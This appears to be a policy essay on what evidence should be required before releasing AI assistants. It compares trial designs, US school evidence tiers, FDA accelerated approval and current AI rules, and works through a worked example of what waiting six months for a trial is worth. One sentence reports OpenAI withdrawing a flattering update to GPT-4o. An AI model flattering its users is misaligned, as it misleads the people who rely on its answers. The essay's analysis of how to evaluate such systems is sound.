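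The guidelines are less cautious about effect size. Where no better estimate exists, they suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 SD, three or four times the median effect in education trials. A trial planned to detect 0.3 SD at the stricter threshold needs about 590 people. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, that trial has about a 6% chance of detecting it. Researchers who follow this advice when studying long-term learning would make few false claims but miss most real effects.

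The guidelines also call random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available, because people choose for themselves whether to adopt it. Sims and colleagues exclude that case, so the two positions need not conflict. The same guideline accepts a strong quasi-experiment when a trial isn't feasible, though the framework has no detailed advice on how to run one. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines leads to better research.

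### Watching a few people closely

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States observed ten people without laboratory experience attempting a common procedure, half of them with access to ChatGPT. They conclude that seeking statistical power "does not make sense" for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much, and that researchers should instead record in detail what people do, where they make mistakes and how they respond to the AI.

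Watching people closely can reveal problems that a success rate would not show. While preparing the study, the researchers saw a version of ChatGPT repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Even five users are enough to reveal common problems. If a problem affects half of all users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will run into it.

But such a small study cannot show whether AI makes people more successful. Given two attempts each, four of the five people with ChatGPT and three of the five without it completed the procedure, which is almost no evidence of an effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That may be reasonable when a company is looking for ways to make a product safer, but it is much less convincing when someone has to decide whether to release it.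 Varied circumstances are a reason to study more people rather than to give up on measuring the average.

In *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, a commentary for Brookings, Alicea and McCormick (2026) suggest that developers start with quick, small studies to find out whether teachers and pupils can use a tool and whether it changes what they do. One current study, for instance, compares a standard AI coach for teachers with a version that puts more emphasis on student-centred teaching. Large randomized trials would come later, once the tool is stable and the early results are promising.

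A staged plan would probably have saved money on Khanmigo, the AI tutor that pupils seldom wrote to. Researchers could have found the low use in a few weeks of records from a few schools before a two-year trial began. But AI products may never become stable, and a company could always say that its tool isn't ready for a large trial while millions of people use it. The early stages also rely on proxies, such as changes in how teachers teach, which don't guarantee that pupils learn more. A staged plan therefore needs a fixed point, such as a date or a number of users, at which the larger trial has to start.

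### A design for each question

| Question about an assistant | Most suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where do people get stuck when they use it? | Close observation of a few users | Cannot show how common or harmful a problem is |
| Does a particular feature or way of using it help people learn? | Small randomized trial with an unaided test | Says little about the size of the effect in ordinary use |
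| Which of two versions is better for users? | Randomized comparison of versions | Both may be worse than no assistant |
| Should schools keep using a tutor that many have already adopted? | Staggered rollout, ideally in random order, or a comparison with similar schools | Without random order, bias may be as large as a small effect |
| What happens to people who use it because someone offers it? | Random encouragement | Needs a very large trial if few people respond |
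| How do its effects change as models and users change? | Standing trial | Needs lasting funding and access to old versions |
| What happens to users' skills and relationships over many years? | Cohort study with random offers to some members | People drop out, and the products change |
| Does it affect people who don't use it? | Randomizing the share of users in each area | Needs many separate areas |
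| Does a change to it affect a rare, serious harm? | Random release to millions of users, linked to health records | Depends on the company and on users' consent |

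## What evidence should a decision to deploy an assistant require?

Companies, schools and governments have to decide whether to release, buy or withdraw an assistant despite the uncertainty every study leaves. How much evidence they should require first depends partly on whether they would rather risk releasing a harmful product or delaying a useful one. American education and drug regulation both have rules about how much evidence is required, and those rules have been in force long enough for their weaknesses to show.

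### Evidence tiers in American schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main US federal law on schools since 2015, encourages and sometimes requires schools to spend federal money on "evidence-based" programmes. It recognises four tiers of evidence. The Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) explains them, along with the stricter criteria the department applies to competitive grants.

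| Tier | What the law requires | What the department adds for competitive grants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A significant benefit in at least one well-run experiment | At least 350 people, more than one site, no overriding significant harm |
| Moderate | A significant benefit in at least one well-run quasi-experiment | The same |
| Promising | A significant benefit in at least one correlational study that adjusts for selection bias | Nothing further |
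| Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that the programme is likely to help, and continuing efforts to study its effects | A written account of how the programme should work |

According to the California Department of Education, schools need evidence from one of the top three tiers only for money set aside for school improvement. The fourth tier is enough for the law's other main programmes.

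Sounder study designs earn higher tiers, and the top rating in a grant competition requires the people studied to overlap with those who will get the programme. An American district therefore couldn't rely on Google's trial in Sierra Leone for that rating. But a programme needs only one trial that found a significant benefit, and trials that found no significant effect don't count against it. If ten separate trials tested a useless tutor, there would be a 22% chance that at least one found a significant benefit. The department advises schools to look at what most studies found, but the legal definition doesn't require this.

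The minimum sample of 350 people is also small. In a trial that individually assigns that many people, an estimate must reach 0.21 SD to be significant. If a tutor's true effect is 0.06 SD, any trial of this size that earns it the top rating will overstate the effect by a factor of at least 3.5. The third tier requires even weaker evidence. The Arizona study that compared users of the AI tutor Goblins with similar pupils would probably qualify if its result is significant, although motivation may explain the whole difference.

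The What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that grades education research, judges whether studies meet these standards. It has sometimes accepted a poor proxy. Straight Talk on Evidence (2018), a website that examines claims about social programmes, cites New Chance, a programme that offered education and job training to young mothers on low incomes. The clearinghouse rated its effect on completing school as "potentially positive" because it raised the share of mothers who earned a GED, an alternative to a high school diploma, by 12 percentage points. But in the same randomized trial, the share who earned a regular diploma fell by 3.5 points, employment did not improve, and the mothers' emotional well-being got slightly worse. Straight Talk on Evidence also criticizes the clearinghouse for treating small preliminary studies as equal to large, more definitive ones. The clearinghouse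 has since revised its handbook, so newer ratings may avoid some of these mistakes.

It is also slow. The Institute of Education Sciences (2026), which runs the clearinghouse, acknowledges that its most comprehensive reviews take up to three years, that fewer people now use the service, and that researchers have little incentive to repeat each other's studies. A strategy report on the institute's future proposes that the clearinghouse stop reviewing single studies and concentrate on practical guides for teachers. It still reviews them for now, and Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026) counts 271 new reviews between October and early February.

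An AI product may be gone before a three-year review ends. The tiers also give a programme a rating with no expiry date, so a company could earn a rating with one model, replace the model the following month and keep advertising the rating.

### Approving drugs on a proxy

Drug companies test a new medicine in phases. Phase 1 examines safety and dosage, and about 70% of drugs move on to phase 2, according to the FDA, the US drug regulator. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug for between several months and two years. Larger phase 3 trials then usually test whether the drug benefits patients, before the regulator decides whether to approve it. More people are exposed to the drug only as evidence about it accumulates, which is probably the most useful idea for AI developers to borrow.

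Since 1992 the FDA has also had a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. It can approve such a drug based on a proxy, such as tumour shrinkage, if the company then runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes how this has worked. Edward Cliff and colleagues followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years. By then, trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43%, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, including at least nine with no shown benefit. Companies had withdrawn another 22%, and trials for the remaining 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

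Even the confirmatory trials often rely on proxies. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs with accelerated approval and found that for 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a proxy as its main outcome. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival.

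An unconfirmed benefit may still be real, and someone with a fatal disease may reasonably accept the uncertainty. The larger problem is that the regulator loses much of its influence over a company once the drug has regular approval, as Cliff points out. The system has improved in some ways. The time taken to withdraw a drug without a confirmed benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period he studied. A law from the end of 2022 also lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes criteria for this.

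Frederick Hess, director of education policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that schools can use research the way doctors do. In Education Next's *No, Educators and Policymakers Shouldn't Just 'Do What the Research Shows'*, he argues that doctors can repeat what worked in a drug trial because the trial specifies an exact treatment, whereas states and districts rarely copy a successful policy precisely. AI assistants fall somewhere between the two, because a company can give everyone the same software, but people use it in very different ways and the company keeps changing it.

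Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, but people use the same assistant for homework, medical questions and companionship, so a single approval would cover many effects that nobody had tested. But a company can change or withdraw an online assistant within hours, so it can more easily act on what it learns after release.

### What current rules require

Most rules for advanced AI require companies to test their models, which is different from measuring how the models affect users. Paskov and colleagues summarize the main rules. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report publicly on safety evaluations. Companies have also written voluntary frameworks that set risk thresholds and use evaluations to check whether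 a model has reached them.

The two state laws and the company frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as an assistant helping someone make weapons. None appears to require a company to find out whether students who use its assistant learn less, or whether lonely users become lonelier.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the rules in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US as of February 2025. Only the EU required developers to monitor and report on the uses and impacts of their most advanced systems after release. Those reports could cover ordinary users, but a developer could probably meet the requirement without a comparison group, and a count of problems without one doesn't show whether the assistant caused them.

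### One trial, four new models

Researchers run trials with people to inform decisions about releasing AI, but these trials often study misuse. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with experts, and seven of the studies examined, at least in part, whether AI could help an attacker.

The trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the organisation Active Site, shows how hard it is to get such evidence in time. It followed 153 beginners doing laboratory work for eight weeks and found no significant effect of language models on overall success, though participants with the models got further on many of the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

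According to a post for METR by one of the organizers, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended.

The trial was still useful. Most experts had expected the models to help more, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. A small revision seems right, because the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate. The trial also established how often beginners succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement and will make later trials easier to interpret.

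The organizer proposes that companies keep testing each model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, while researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean for real people. One trial could cover several models, since most of its costs are fixed, but it would need many more participants to detect differences between the models.

This plan works only if companies can reverse their decisions. If a trial shows that a model needs stronger safeguards, a company that runs the model on its own computers can add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But no company can recall a model that people have downloaded. The organizer also excludes cases where even a few months of risk would be intolerable or the next trial is too far away.

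Whether the effects are reversible also matters for ordinary users. A company can quickly switch off an AI tutor, but pupils who learned too little from it for a year will still have lost that time.

### What six months of waiting is worth

Suppose a company has a product that will last 24 months before something replaces it. There is a 70% chance that it benefits each user by 1 unit over that time and a 30% chance that it harms each user by 2 units. Either effect would build up evenly. A six-month trial would show for certain whether the product helps or harms users.

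If the company releases the product and never tests it, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.10 per user. If it waits for the trial, it avoids all the harm but loses a quarter of the benefit, so the expected value is 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525. It could also release the product immediately, run the trial at the same time, and withdraw the product after six months if it proves harmful.

| Choice | Outcome if the product helps | Outcome if it harms | Expected value |
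|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a trial | 1 | −2 | 0.10 |
| Wait six months for the trial | 0.75 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Release now, withdraw after six months if harmful | 1 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| The same, but the full harm is permanent by then | 1 | −2 | 0.10 |
| Release to 5% of users, then to everyone if it helps | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.526 |

Running a trial is worth more than five times as much as releasing the product without one, whether we release it now or wait for the results. Releasing now beats waiting by only 0.025, which is the expected value of using an untested product for six months (a quarter of 0.10). If the chance that the product helps were below two thirds, this value would be negative, and waiting would be better.

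Releasing now also depends on the company actually withdrawing a harmful product. If it might ignore the result, because the product is popular or profitable, the expected value is

0.10 + 0.45 × chance of withdrawal

This exceeds 0.525 only if the chance of withdrawal is above 94%. The record of accelerated approval gives little reason to expect that, even with a regulator in charge. Permanent harm also weakens the case for releasing now. Waiting becomes the better choice if more than 29% of the harm has become permanent after six months. If all of it has, releasing now is no better than releasing blind.

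The release to 5% of users is almost as good as the best option when harm is reversible, and it is still worth 0.504 when harm is permanent, so a company that doesn't know how permanent the harm would be gives up very little by starting small. The 5% can also be the trial's treatment group, with the comparison group drawn from the other 95%.

A real trial would be less decisive. If it gave the right answer only 60% of the time, waiting for it would be worth 0.135, hardly more than releasing the assistant without waiting. If it took longer than about 21 months, waiting would be worth less than releasing immediately, even if the answer were certain to be right. The calculation is therefore a reason to run good trials, and also a reason not to require evidence about effects over ten years before anyone can use a product that lasts two years.

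### Proof before release

The record of education research is a good reason to demand proof. The programmes in the 141 large trials had already looked promising, but few showed clear evidence of a benefit. A sensible design and a successful pilot are therefore weak reasons to expect an AI tutor to work. A comparison group is also easier to find before a release than after it, and a company that can't sell its product until a trial ends has a strong incentive to finish the trial.

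Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes introducing AI tools in stages. A school district would try a new tool in a few low-stakes classrooms for a semester, then with perhaps 5% of students. Every school would get it only after two consecutive positive independent evaluations, about 30 months after the start. By then, the product in the example would have been obsolete for six months.

Useful tools could easily fail such a test. Suppose a district with 10,000 students randomly chooses 5% of them, or 500, to use a tutor with a typical true effect of 0.10 SD, and compares them with everyone else. The chance of finding a statistically significant benefit is about 59%. If the tutor had to show a significant benefit at both stages, with 500 students using it at each, it would pass only about a third of the time. A tutor with a true effect of 0.06 SD would pass much less often.

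### Release with monitoring

Others would let companies release their products unless there is evidence of harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz whom Casper and colleagues quote, argues that governments should make new AI rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. More cautiously, 17 researchers wrote in 2024 that far-reaching restrictions should require a high standard of evidence about the risks.

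Delaying deployment can also harm people, although they are harder to identify. If Google's tutor helps students in Sierra Leone as much as its trial suggests, students with few qualified teachers go without that help for every term it is delayed. Ordinary use can also reveal problems that researchers had not thought to test for.

Monitoring works best when harm is quick and obvious. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days because users could see what was wrong. But the Turkish students who learned less with GPT-4 didn't notice, so reading complaints would not have revealed the harm. To detect slow or hidden harm, a company has to keep some users on an older version or without the product, and test them alongside users of the new version. Without this comparison, a company that plans to monitor an assistant after release can easily end up never running a trial of it.

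### Precaution without waiting for proof

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about AI's risks is a reason to regulate. They consider the existing evidence biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure, and much of the research depends on industry money. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation, though they acknowledge that people who want evidence-based AI policy have varied motives.

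Casper and colleagues base their proposal on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a certain product is a substantive rule, while a requirement to document risks is a process rule. Uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it makes process rules more urgent, because they produce the missing evidence. The proposal lists 15 goals for process rules, including independent risk assessments, reports on impacts after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

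They expect two objections. The first is that the requirements might burden developers, and they reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what is required. The second is that the rules might lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

This argument is persuasive but incomplete. The same bias can also hide benefits, since it is as hard to measure whether a patient worries less or a student finally understands algebra as it is to measure a lost friendship. Documents also don't show what would have happened without the AI system, and none of the 15 goals specifically calls for comparing people who have one with people who don't. A rule requiring companies to release major products to users in a random order where possible, and to share the results,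 would fit the argument well and produce the scarcest kind of evidence.

### Matching the standard to the decision

These positions conflict less if the standard of evidence depends on the decision. A harmless, easily reversed experiment in one classroom doesn't need proof, but an irreversible release to millions of people does if it could do serious harm. Process rules make sense for nearly every company with many users.

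| Decision | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher tries a tutor with one class | A check of its answers and of what happens to pupils' data | A short test without AI |
| A company updates an assistant that millions use | A randomized comparison with the current version among a small share of users, judged by more than ratings and time spent | A random group that keeps the old version for several months |
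| A government buys a tutor for all its schools | A trial in ordinary schools, with an unaided test, that rules out a serious loss of learning | A rollout in random order, with tests a year or more later |
| A company launches an AI companion for teenagers | A randomized trial with teenagers lasting several months that measures loneliness and friendships | Independent follow-up for years |
| A developer publishes a model that anyone can download and that might help someone cause mass harm | Strong evidence, including trials with people, that it adds very little risk | Monitoring, though it can't undo the release |

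For a government buying a tutor, the table lists a non-inferiority trial, which has to rule out a serious loss rather than prove a benefit. Suppose the government would accept a loss of up to 0.10 SD because the tutor frees teachers for other work. If the tutor really has no effect, a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 3,100 pupils to rule out a larger loss. If the tutor really adds 0.10 SD, about 780 are enough, because the true effect is then twice as far from the limit. Proving that 0.10 SD benefit would take about 3,100. A harmful tutor will rarely pass the non-inferiority test.

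The value of a trial also depends on the number of users. In the earlier example, waiting for a trial was worth 0.425 units more per user than releasing the product without one. If one unit is worth $10, that is $4.25 per user, so a trial that costs $1.9 million breaks even at about 450,000 users. A developer would have little excuse for skipping such a trial for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, though requiring one for an app with 2,000 users would be unreasonable.

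Whoever decides to deploy an assistant should also state in advance what result would lead them to stop. The threshold of p < 0.005 may suit published claims, but a company that waited for evidence this strong before withdrawing a harmful product would often wait too long. The FDA's experience suggests that a company should start its trial before release and set a date to withdraw the product if the trial has not produced a result. It should also develop possible safeguards before the trial ends, as the organizer of the Active Site trial recommends, because they can take months to build. Trials will still miss very rare harms, so products with many users also need incident reports and linked health records.

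### Who should pay, and who should run the studies

Companies profit from their assistants and should pay for most of the research, but they shouldn't control it. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, analysed studies from the What Works Clearinghouse. For the same programme, studies that the developer had run or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. At that ratio, a tutor that adds 0.10 SD in independent studies would add 0.17 SD on average in its maker's studies. The reasons are not entirely clear, but Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. They recommend that researchers register their studies in advance.

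A shared fund would let companies pay for evaluations without controlling them. Each company could pay in proportion to its number of users, and an independent body could choose the questions and the evaluators. One cent a year for each of a billion users would raise $10 million, enough for five trials as expensive as Active Site's. The Education Endowment Foundation already does something similar for English schools.

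Several proposals offer partial solutions. The Active Site organiser suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. Schwartz and Waters describe a forum in which sponsoring organisations support large shared trials instead of each building its own. Paskov and colleagues think public and philanthropic funders are best placed to support work that no single organisation has a reason to do. Brookings suggests a permanent network of volunteer school districts that could test new tools every term.

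Safety institutes are a natural choice for research on misuse because they can handle secret information, but education and health researchers know far more about measuring learning or loneliness. All of them would need experienced staff. The Active Site organizer found that money was less of an obstacle than finding people who could run a large trial well, so a fund that paid for permanent teams would probably achieve more than one that paid for one study at a time.
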